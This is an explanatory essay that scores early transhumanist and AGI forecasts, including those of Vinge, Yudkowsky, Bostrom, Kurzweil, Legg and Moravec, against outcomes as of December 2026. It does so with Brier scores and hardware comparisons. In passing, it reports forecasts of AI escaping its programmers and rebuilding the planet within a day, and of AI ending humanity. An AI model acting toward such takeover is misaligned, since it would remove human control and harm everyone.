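# How Accurate Were Early AGI Enthusiasts' Forecasts of Assistants, Nanoelectronics and Human-Level AI?

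## Who made these forecasts, and how can they be scored?

Between the late 1980s and about 2012, several small, overlapping groups, most of them in the United States, published forecasts about computing. The forecasts covered software assistants that would know their owners, machines that would build things molecule by molecule, computers as powerful as a brain, and artificial intelligence (AI) that could think as well as a person. Many included dates, many of which have now passed. The forecasters were academics, engineers, science-fiction writers and enthusiastic amateurs who read one another closely. They also drew on two writers with large public audiences, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

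### The communities

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to push past the limits of the human body and mind. They formed around the magazine *Extropy*. Max More and Tom Morrow published its first issue in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 (Bostrom, 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). The magazine covered nanotechnology and machine intelligence alongside life extension, electronic money and ways to abolish income tax. Much of the argument took place on an email list that began in 1991 (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). The institute also held conferences in California, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, gave the keynote in Santa Monica in 1995.

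Eric Drexler's circle was older and more technical. Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in the spring of 1986 and founded the Foresight Institute at the same time to promote its ideas. The book centers on the molecular assembler, a proposed machine that builds objects by placing molecules one at a time under computer control. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler linked assemblers to AI because someone would have to work out which arrangements of atoms were useful, and he expected automated design software to do much of that work. In October 1989 the institute brought 150 invited researchers to Palo Alto for a meeting that its *1989* describes as the first comprehensive conference on nanotechnology.

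Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2000 to 2006, the institute intended to build the kind of AI that others were only forecasting. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its tax forms from those years, which gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant that the system's goals would be good for people.

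The AGI community came last. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel helped run a small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006 and then a full conference at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. In his *Announcement* (2007), sent to a mailing list about the Singularity, Goertzel said he hoped the conference would turn AGI into a coherent field, and he also invited non-academics. According to AGI-08 (2008), the conference's own page, more than 130 people came and the organisers accepted 49 of 66 papers.

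These four groups overlapped. When the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the Singularity in 1998, he held the open part on the Extropians' email list. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) names all 34 people he invited, including More, Drexler, Moravec, Minsky, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. The overlap matters for scoring because ten people who take their estimate of the brain's computing power from the same book will tend to be right or wrong together, so their forecasts are closer to one forecast than to ten.

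### AGI, human-level AI and the Singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the wide range of mental tasks people can, unlike a program built for one task, such as playing chess. Williams (2007) circulated the call for papers for the Memphis conference, *CFP*, which gives the founders' reason for wanting a separate term. AI researchers had set out to build thinking machines, found this very hard, and settled for systems that did one narrow thing well.

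The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is at least a decade older than the conference. Gubrud (1997) used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for an earlier Foresight conference that warned of arms races. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any part of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious.

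Human-level AI means AI that matches people at mental work. Forecasters used the phrase loosely, and some wrote only "AI". In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) still used "AI" for a machine of "human-comparable cognitive performance", though they conceded in a footnote that "AGI" would be less ambiguous.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set out the idea of the Singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He argued that once minds greater than human exist, they will drive progress, including the design of still better minds, and events will move too fast for anyone to foresee beforehand. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways such minds could arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and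 biological improvement of the brain. A Singularity could therefore happen without AGI. Rapid technical progress alone would not count as one, since Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential.

### The four verdicts

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date and an outcome that somebody else could check, which rules out much of the literature. Armstrong and colleagues sort statements about future AI into timelines, conditional scenarios, plans, and general remarks about the field, and only the timelines can be scored. For example, "If cheap, copyable human-level AI arrives, mass unemployment will follow" is a scenario, and nobody can mark it right or wrong until the condition holds.

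There are four verdicts, all as of December 2026. *Met on time* means the outcome came by the stated date. *Met late* means it came after that date. *Not met* means the date has passed and the outcome has not come. *Still open* means the outcome has not come and the date is still ahead.

The mechanism behind a forecast is judged separately from its outcome. A forecaster in 1995 might have written that computers would translate newspapers passably by 2015 because linguists would by then have written down all the rules of grammar. The translation came on time, but grammar rules had little to do with it. A single score would hide the error about the mechanism, which is the more useful result, because a forecaster who was right for the wrong reason has given no grounds for trusting the next forecast.

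Some forecasters gave a range of years and a probability instead of a single date. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have given an 80% chance that a robot would earn a chef's diploma between 2011 and 2030. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened within the interval and 0 if it did not. This forecaster would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if a robot earned the diploma in those years and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none did. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

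As of December 2026, no robot chef has appeared and the interval is still open, so the forecast can't be scored yet, but there is a little evidence. If the forecaster's 80% is spread evenly over the twenty years, at 4% a year, with the other 20% on "after 2030 or never", the sixteen years that have passed account for 64%. That leaves a 36% chance of seeing no robot by now. A sceptic who gave the same interval only 5% would have put that chance at 96%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about 2.7 to 1. But if a robot graduates in 2028, the forecaster will have given that year 4% and the sceptic 0.25%, and the evidence will favour the forecaster by 16 to 1.

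Even a closed interval gives only weak evidence of skill. Suppose a careful forecaster's 80% intervals contain the event 80% of the time, and an overconfident forecaster's contain it only half the time. A single hit then favours the forecaster being careful by 1.6 to 1, and eight hits in ten separate forecasts do so by about 7 to 1. Judging skill therefore takes many forecasts, and most people in these communities made only a few that can be checked.

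### Three traps

Vague wording is the most common problem, even in careful forecasts such as Vinge's. In the abstract of his paper, he says that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. In the body, he says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He added these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. A scorer could use the abstract to mark the forecast as not met, or the later sentence to mark it as still open. The later sentence should govern because it is more specific, so the forecast is still open. However, it can't be given a Brier score because Vinge gave no probability.

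Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, without exaggerating or weakening it, and warn that this version often has less content than the original seemed to have. It also helps if someone other than the forecaster does the scoring. When the team had volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

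People also remember forecasts selectively. The statistician I. J. Good is famous for arguing in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but this failed forecast, which Vinge quotes along with the argument, gets much less attention. Other forecasters become known for one lucky date while their other predictions are forgotten. The remedy is to collect forecasts before looking at how they turned out, as Armstrong and Sotala did in compiling a database of past AI predictions. This is only partly possible for the Extropians, because subscribers agreed to keep the mailing list's early discussions private and the public archives start in the mid-1990s.

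Another problem is that people read old terms in their present sense. The standard example is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. People often cite a different bar, a 30% rate of mistaken identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was never the test's criterion. A forecaster who wrote "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2020" may have had either bar in mind.

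The meaning of "AGI" has drifted further. METR's *AGI* (2025), a short paper from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI and put ChatGPT at the lowest, "Emerging AGI". A forecast of AGI by 2023 would have come true by the standard of that lowest level, but failed badly by Gubrud's definition. Each forecast therefore has to be scored by its author's own definition, if the author gave one.

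### Yardsticks for human-level AI

Often the author supplied none. For those cases there are four yardsticks, and AI had met some of them by December 2026.

Machines can now hold a text conversation that passes for human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time. The result holds up outside English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to give the machine away. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Machines have done worse in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human speakers of English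 passed as human 86.7% of the time and the best of eleven voice systems 37.8%, though stronger models have appeared since.

AI has met the standard of doing professional work for many tasks, most clearly in software, but not for whole jobs. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can finish, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Less than three weeks earlier, the best model reached that success rate on tasks of an hour and a half.

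Making original discoveries: met in 2026, when AI systems proved long-open conjectures in mathematics.

Replacing skilled workers across all non-physical occupations is the strictest of the four, and it has not been met. The best evidence on how far off it may be is a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was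 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

Readers can easily overlook the word "supposing". Someone who held the experts' median views would give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds at some point between. However, the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. It answered between 20 April and 11 May, before the autumn's mathematics results. The experts' median forecast for METR's measure at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the Mythos preview had come within about twenty minutes of that before the survey closed.

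## When did they expect human-level AI, and how do those dates look now?

The 2026 expert panel put AGI around 2050. The Extropians and their allies had mostly put it, or something well beyond it, between 2005 and 2033. By December 2026, all of their forecasts that had come due had failed. Three of the best-known forecasts have deadlines coming soon: Ray Kurzweil's in 2029, Vernor Vinge's in 2030 and Nick Bostrom's in 2033.

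The enthusiasts forecast three different events. Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg wrote about machines at the human level, Vinge and Bostrom about minds greater than human, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his boldest messages, about the end of human life in its present form. Several of them expected each event to follow very quickly after the one before, so they had little reason to date them separately, but anyone scoring the forecasts has to distinguish them.

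### The dated forecasts

Vinge based his 2005 to 2030 range for greater-than-human intelligence on the steady growth of computer hardware. In the magazine version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he also said such intelligence might never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate hardware design, and nothing would ever "wake up".

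Vinge revisited the range twice without changing it. In a 2003 note included in the anthology reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still thought it reasonable. In the notes for a July 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he wrote that friends kept asking whether the world was on schedule, and he answered yes. He also described the event more strictly, as creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Machines now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, but they do not surpass people in every dimension, so the forecast is still open, with four years left.

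Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, was a teenager when he began posting dates to the Extropians' email list. In November 1996 he put the Singularity at about 2025. In Yudkowsky (1996), *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he took the brain's power to be 10¹⁷ operations per second and that of the computers of the day to be 10¹², a gap of 100,000 times, or about 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, computers would close the gap in about 25 years, late in 2021. After that, the computers would do the research, and each doubling would take eighteen months of their own time. Because they would run twice as fast after each doubling, the calendar time would keep halving: eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and so on, for a total of three years. That gives late 2024, which he rounded to approximately 2025. The forecast was not met.

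Eleven months later he brought the date forward by seventeen years. "I think that the most probable time is actually 2008," he wrote in Yudkowsky (1997), *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, and he called the reasoning his "oddest calculating method yet". He believed that forecasters in 1980 had expected the Singularity in 2035 and those in 1995 expected it in 2020, so the expected date was moving one year earlier for every year that passed. At that rate, the current date and the expected date would meet at 2007.5.

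That calculation uses two data points and no facts about computers or minds. Yudkowsky supplied the earlier data point from memory, crediting the 2035 figure to the roboticist Hans Moravec and dating it to 1980, or possibly 1984. With 1984, the same method gives 2005 or 2006. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". The 2008 forecast was not met either.

In October 1998 Yudkowsky expected that by 2050 "at the absolute latest", barring a war that destroyed civilization, there would be "nothing recognizably mortal, much less human, in our Solar System". *Re: QUICKIE PREDICTION NEEDED* (Yudkowsky, 1998) lists the technologies he thought would lead there, including brain implants, networked computers and the manipulation of single atoms. He thought they would converge in about 2025, and that a single breakthrough could bring this change as early as 2005.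 When another member doubted that everyone would agree to live as software, Yudkowsky replied that nobody would get a choice. The 2025 date has passed, but it is too early to judge the 2050 limit.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky attached probabilities to his dates, which few others in these circles did. The arithmetic of that forecast is covered below. By 2001 he was forecasting the progress of his own project. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the Singularity Institute's best guess that its final AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Its AI had not reached transhumanity by 2020.

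Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and called 2005 preferable. The missed dates show that his plan failed, but they are often wrongly cited as a failed forecast. He chose them as a deadline for building the AI before someone built destructive nanotechnology, and he wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more guarded. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlined the case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He expected powerful enough hardware by 2025 at the latest. For the software, he proposed copying the brain's way of learning. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in fifteen years, by 2012, but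 they did not. In postscripts from 2005 and 2008, he noted that no breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

Bostrom's forecast should be scored by its 2008 postscript, which, like Vinge's later sentence, is more specific than what came before it. Bostrom explained there that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50%. The forecast is still open. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2033, the forecast will be a modest success by the postscript, even though it would be a miss by the 1998 abstract.

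In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029, with the Turing test as the sign of its arrival, and he kept that date in a new book in 2024. The forecast is still open. Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment have already taken a machine for the human more often than not, so the test was passed early if a five-minute chat is enough. But Kurzweil used the test as a stand-in for the full range of human intelligence, which a short chat does not cover.

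Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, made the most careful forecast in this group while working among neuroscientists in London. At the end of 2009, in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he noted that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He then tried to be more exact. His most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028 because he gave some chance to the 2030s, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He thought computing power was no longer the obstacle and the open question was the algorithms. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to do the job of the brain's cortex.

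Legg repeated the forecast unchanged on 31 December 2011, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened, and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. He also predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. The closest match is Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system in which a single network chatted, captioned images, played video games and moved a robot arm. It did not process sound, but it comes close enough to count the forecast as met, between two and three years late.

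Legg's numbers from that period do not quite fit together. His log-normal curve, which starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028, reaches 90% in about 2036. But when asked directly in a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which puts the 90% date about fourteen years later than his curve does. The curve reaches 50% near the end of 2026, so it gave about even odds that human-level AI would not have arrived by now, and its absence counts only mildly against him.

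He has kept to the 2028 figure since. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of AGI by then was still 50–50, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an AI-written profile compiled from archived statements, reports that he repeated the forecast on a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, this time for "minimal AGI", which may be a lower bar. In 2009 Legg had joked that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, which could make his forecast awkward to score. But he himself still placed AGI in the future at the end of 2025, so it did not arrive in the year he had thought most likely.

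| Forecast | Event | Date given | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | About 2025 | Not met |
| Yudkowsky, 1997 | Singularity | 2008 most probable | Not met |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Nothing mortal or human left in the Solar System | By 2050 | Still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033, under 50% (2008 postscript) | Still open |
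| Yudkowsky, June 1999 | End of human life as we know it | 2010–2025, two-thirds | Not met |
| Yudkowsky, June 1999 | The same | 2005–2040, 95% | Still open |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Its own AI passes the human level | 2005–2020 | Not met |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Still open |
| Legg, 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2018–2036, 90%; most likely 2025 | Still open |
| Legg, 2011 | "Proto-AGI" | By 2019 | Met late |

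### Scoring Yudkowsky's 1999 intervals

In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, a reply to a request for fresh ideas about future technology, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he would be "really astonished" if "Life As We Know It" were still around by 2050. He meant human life in the form it took some fifty thousand years ago. He gave a 95% probability that it would end between 2005 and 2040, and a two-thirds probability that it would end between 2010 and 2025.

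The narrower interval closed on 31 December 2025. People still age, work and die as before, so the forecast missed. Its Brier score is (0.67 − 0)², or about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. He forecast the end itself, so the interval is a miss even if the chatbots of 2022 to 2025 were the beginning of the end. He also pictured an abrupt change, in which an AI outgrows its programmers at four in the morning and is rebuilding the planet within a day.

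The wider interval covers 36 calendar years, of which 22 have passed. If the event comes between 2027 and 2040, the forecast will score 0.0025, close to perfect. Otherwise it will score about 0.90, close to the worst possible.

Combining the two intervals gives a provisional score today. Yudkowsky put two-thirds of his probability on 2010–2025, about 28% on the years on either side (2005–2009 and 2026–2040), and the last 5% outside both intervals. If the 28% is spread evenly over its twenty years, at about 1.4% a year, then about three quarters of his probability lay on dates that have now passed without the event. That left at most about a quarter for the event not having happened yet. A sceptic who had allowed only a 5% chance of the event by now would have given that outcome 95%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by nearly 4 to 1. Even if all of the 28% is placed after 2025, the ratio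 stays close to 3 to 1, because 2010–2025 alone held two-thirds of his probability.

The failure of the narrow interval is a reason to doubt the reasoning that produced both intervals. Someone who kept the 1999 view and only ruled out the years that have passed would have 25 percentage points left, about 20 of them between 2027 and 2040. That person would have to believe there is about an 80% chance that human life as we know it ends in the next fourteen years, purely because it hasn't ended so far, and hardly anyone would update that way.

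### "20-30 years in the future"

Not everyone on the list took the dates seriously. Replying to the 2008 forecast in the 1997 thread, the programmer Hal Finney said that the Singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future" and that AI had been that far away since the 1950s. He thought this was because people can guess at the next ten years of technology but have no idea what will happen beyond twenty, so they imagine wonders happening then. He pointed out that when the film *2001* came out, a space station, lunar bases, AI and a crewed mission to Jupiter all seemed plausible by 2001.

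Yudkowsky had two answers. He called the forecasts of the 1950s "wild optimism, not an extrapolation based on previous rates of progress". To the charge that forecasters choose a safe distance, he replied, "2008? How safe is that?" His date turned out to be wrong, but the reply was fair, because eleven years is close enough for people to remember a forecast and hold its author to it. Finney's account of the psychology does not explain a date that near.

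Finney returned to the extrapolation the next day, in a message that Lorrey (1997) quotes in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had extended the curve of the fastest speed any human had travelled and found that it became infinite in 1982, but the curve levelled off. Michael Lorrey, another list member, objected that politics had held spaceflight back. He partly blamed environmentalists and arms control advocates, since nuclear propulsion was expected to be the next big advance, and he wrote that private companies could not legally compete in space until the late 1980s. Lorrey may have been right about the causes, but his objection also granted Finney's point, because a curve of past progress continues only while the conditions behind it do, and someone drawing the curve in 1961 could not see those conditions changing.

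Finney also undermined the starting point of the 2008 calculation. Moravec's 1988 book gave 2010 for a supercomputer equal to the brain and 2030 for a personal computer, and neither date matched the 2035 that Yudkowsky remembered from around 1980. Later forecasts did not follow Yudkowsky's trend either. If the expected date had kept moving a year earlier every year, forecasters in 2005 would have predicted 2010, but Kurzweil predicted 2029 that year.

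### Did the dates recede?

Finney's rule holds up well for new forecasts. Yudkowsky's first date was 29 years away when he gave it, Legg's was 26 years away in 1999, and Kurzweil's was 24 years away in 2005. The middle of Vinge's range was about 24 years ahead, and Bostrom's limit was 35. The median date from experts polled in 2026 was 2050, again 24 years ahead, though they were asked about a strict definition of AGI. The clear exception is Yudkowsky's prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2008.

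The rule fails for individual forecasters, most of whom did not push their dates back over time. Vinge gave the same range in 1993, 2003 and 2010. Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year from 1999 until at least 2011, and he has kept his 50% date of 2028, which is now only two years away. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029. Bostrom kept his date but became less confident in it.

Yudkowsky's dates moved both earlier and later. Between 1996 and 2001 he named, in order, about 2025, 2008, about 2025 again, 2020 (in a 1999 essay), and 2008 or 2010 for his own institute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he declined to give a year but admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

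A forecaster may keep the same date because they have a stable model of the problem or because they have become known for that date, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy. In 2009, Carl Shulman challenged Legg's forecast in the comments under his post, arguing that anyone who puts 90% on an eighteen-year window needs to explain why equally well-informed people disagree. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the ones he had asked gave similar dates, but he conceded this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who strongly disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." The agreement Legg cited was weak evidence, because it came from a handful of people who read the same papers.

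A forecast with a fixed date is useful because it can eventually be checked. The forecasts by Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge can all be judged by the end of 2030, and their dates look far less eccentric than they did in 2009 now that machines can hold conversations and prove theorems.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

People debated Yudkowsky's teenage forecasts again in 2022. By then he was the best-known advocate of the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by careful reasoning, gave his estimate special weight. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that they should not. He called Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology "at best fairly mixed" and thought Yudkowsky tended to state dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel's clearest examples included the institute's dates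 of 2008 or 2010 and a 1999 forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default wipe out humanity.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky had been about twenty at the time. He still thought the nanotechnology case was informative because it closely resembled the current one. In both, Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about a coming technology and held a confident, unusual belief that it would soon destroy everyone.

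Defenders replied on the same forum that this was like digging up someone's school essays. Yudkowsky had long since disowned the writings, and his website told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. The defenders added that the institute had labelled its dates a guess, and that expecting AGI by 2020 was not crazy in 2000. Others answered that disowning a forecast does not remove it from the record. The defenders' best point was that someone who visibly learns from a mistake deserves more trust than someone who would repeat it, but the two sides disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had visibly learned.

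The disclaimer doesn't change the verdicts in the table, because disowning a failed forecast doesn't make it any less wrong. It does affect how far to trust Yudkowsky today, but a blanket disclaimer is weak evidence of learning because it doesn't identify the error. The 2021 dialogue is better evidence. In it, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Only the first can be plotted on a graph, so a date based on the graph alone is worthless. That is a precise criticism of his own 1996 arithmetic, whether or not he had it in mind.

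In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky excused his younger self for naming a bare year by saying that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on things, but he had done so himself that June. He has since called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". That follows from his argument about the graph, but it leaves few later dates to check. One is in his 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which he took the side that AI will have ended the human world by 1 January 2030.

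## Did brain-scale computing power arrive on schedule?

Yudkowsky later argued that computing power is the only ingredient of AGI that people can plot on a graph. Hans Moravec had been studying it since the 1970s, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Finney all based arguments on his figures. His hardware forecasts have been far more accurate than anyone's forecasts of machine minds. Computers reached his 1988 estimate of the human brain's computing power years earlier than he predicted, and they have reached his higher 1998 estimate by the measure that matters most for AI. Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times higher than Moravec's 1998 figure, and computers did not reach it by the earlier date he set.

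### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his calculation on the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and his own field, robot vision, had programs that did similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

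For his 1988 book, he then scaled this up to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expressed this as ten thousand Cray 2s, leading supercomputers of the day that could each just about match one retina. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). He took the brain to be 100,000 times the size of the retina, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion operations per second.

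Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Anatomists put its area at about eleven square centimetres, which would make the brain only a few thousand times larger than the retina and lower the estimate to a few trillion. That would make his forecasts easier to meet, but it shows how much the estimate depends on a single ratio.

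Moravec's last step was to extend the price trend until it met the brain estimate. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, choosing that sum because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) by 2030 required about 26.6 doublings in forty years, or one every eighteen months. Computers had doubled at that pace in the 1980s, and Moravec believed they were doubling every twelve months by the late 1990s, so his date allowed for some slowdown.

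These steps produced two sets of forecasts. The 1988 forecasts, which Hal Finney cited in his 1997 exchange with Yudkowsky, were that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for human-level AI before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. In 2004, Moravec misremembered the second price as $10,000. In the 1998 paper, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, but still predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030, because computing costs had fallen faster than he had expected.

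### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he counted the match as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so he could have called one three-thousandth plausible if his brain estimate had been a hundred times higher.

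Bostrom made a better check using the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one, because the brain seems to contain much redundancy and a program could imitate a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each one. He later noted that an estimate based on the early stages of hearing also came to about 10¹⁴. This agreement is evidence for the lower figure, but it covers only the brain's simplest processing, and the cortex may work differently.

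Simulating neurons in fine biological detail would take far more. Bostrom estimated about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, based on the Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute launched in 2005. El Capitan, the American machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024, does less than a tenth of that. Whether brain-scale computing has arrived therefore depends partly on how much of the brain's detail matters for thinking, which nobody knows. The forecasts can still be scored, because each forecaster named his own figure.

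### Moravec's marks against real machines

Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations per second early this century. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 36 trillion on the standard benchmark in 2002, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the $10 million in the forecast. By 2004, about six years early, Virginia Tech had met the forecast by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. Moravec puts that system's speed at over 10 trillion operations per second and its cost at about $6 million, or a little under $4 million in 1988 dollars.

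The forecast personal computer also arrived early. In 2017, $1,000 from 1988 was worth about $2,070. That year Nvidia began selling the GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that did 11 trillion operations per second, for $699, which left nearly $1,400 for the rest of the computer. Even without adjusting for inflation, $1,000 was more than enough by 2020, when Microsoft sold the Xbox Series X, a complete machine that did 12 trillion operations per second, for $499.

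The 1998 mark of 100 trillion is harder to score because the answer depends on how the machine stores its numbers. Computers can hold a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 binary digits, or bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them at once. Supercomputer benchmarks use 64 bits, graphics traditionally uses 32, and neural networks tolerate 16 or fewer. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, has these approximate peak speeds:

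| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Multiple of Moravec's 100 trillion | Share of Kurzweil's 20,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.008% |
| 32-bit | 105 | 1.05 | 0.5% |
| 16-bit | 420 | 4.2 | 2% |
| 8-bit | 840 | 8.4 | 4% |
| 4-bit | 1,700 | 17 | 8% |

The same card is a thousand times faster at the bottom of the table than at the top. At 64 bits it falls short of the 1988 mark. It just passes the 1998 mark at 32 bits, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,950 when the card appeared, so the card alone used up the whole budget. Shops have also often charged well above the list price. A buyer who needs money for the rest of the computer might choose the $999 RTX 5080, which does 56 trillion at 32 bits. That is a little less than one doubling short of the 1998 mark, with three years left.

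At 16 bits, home computers had passed the mark by 2020, when Nvidia's RTX 3080 did about 119 trillion for $699.

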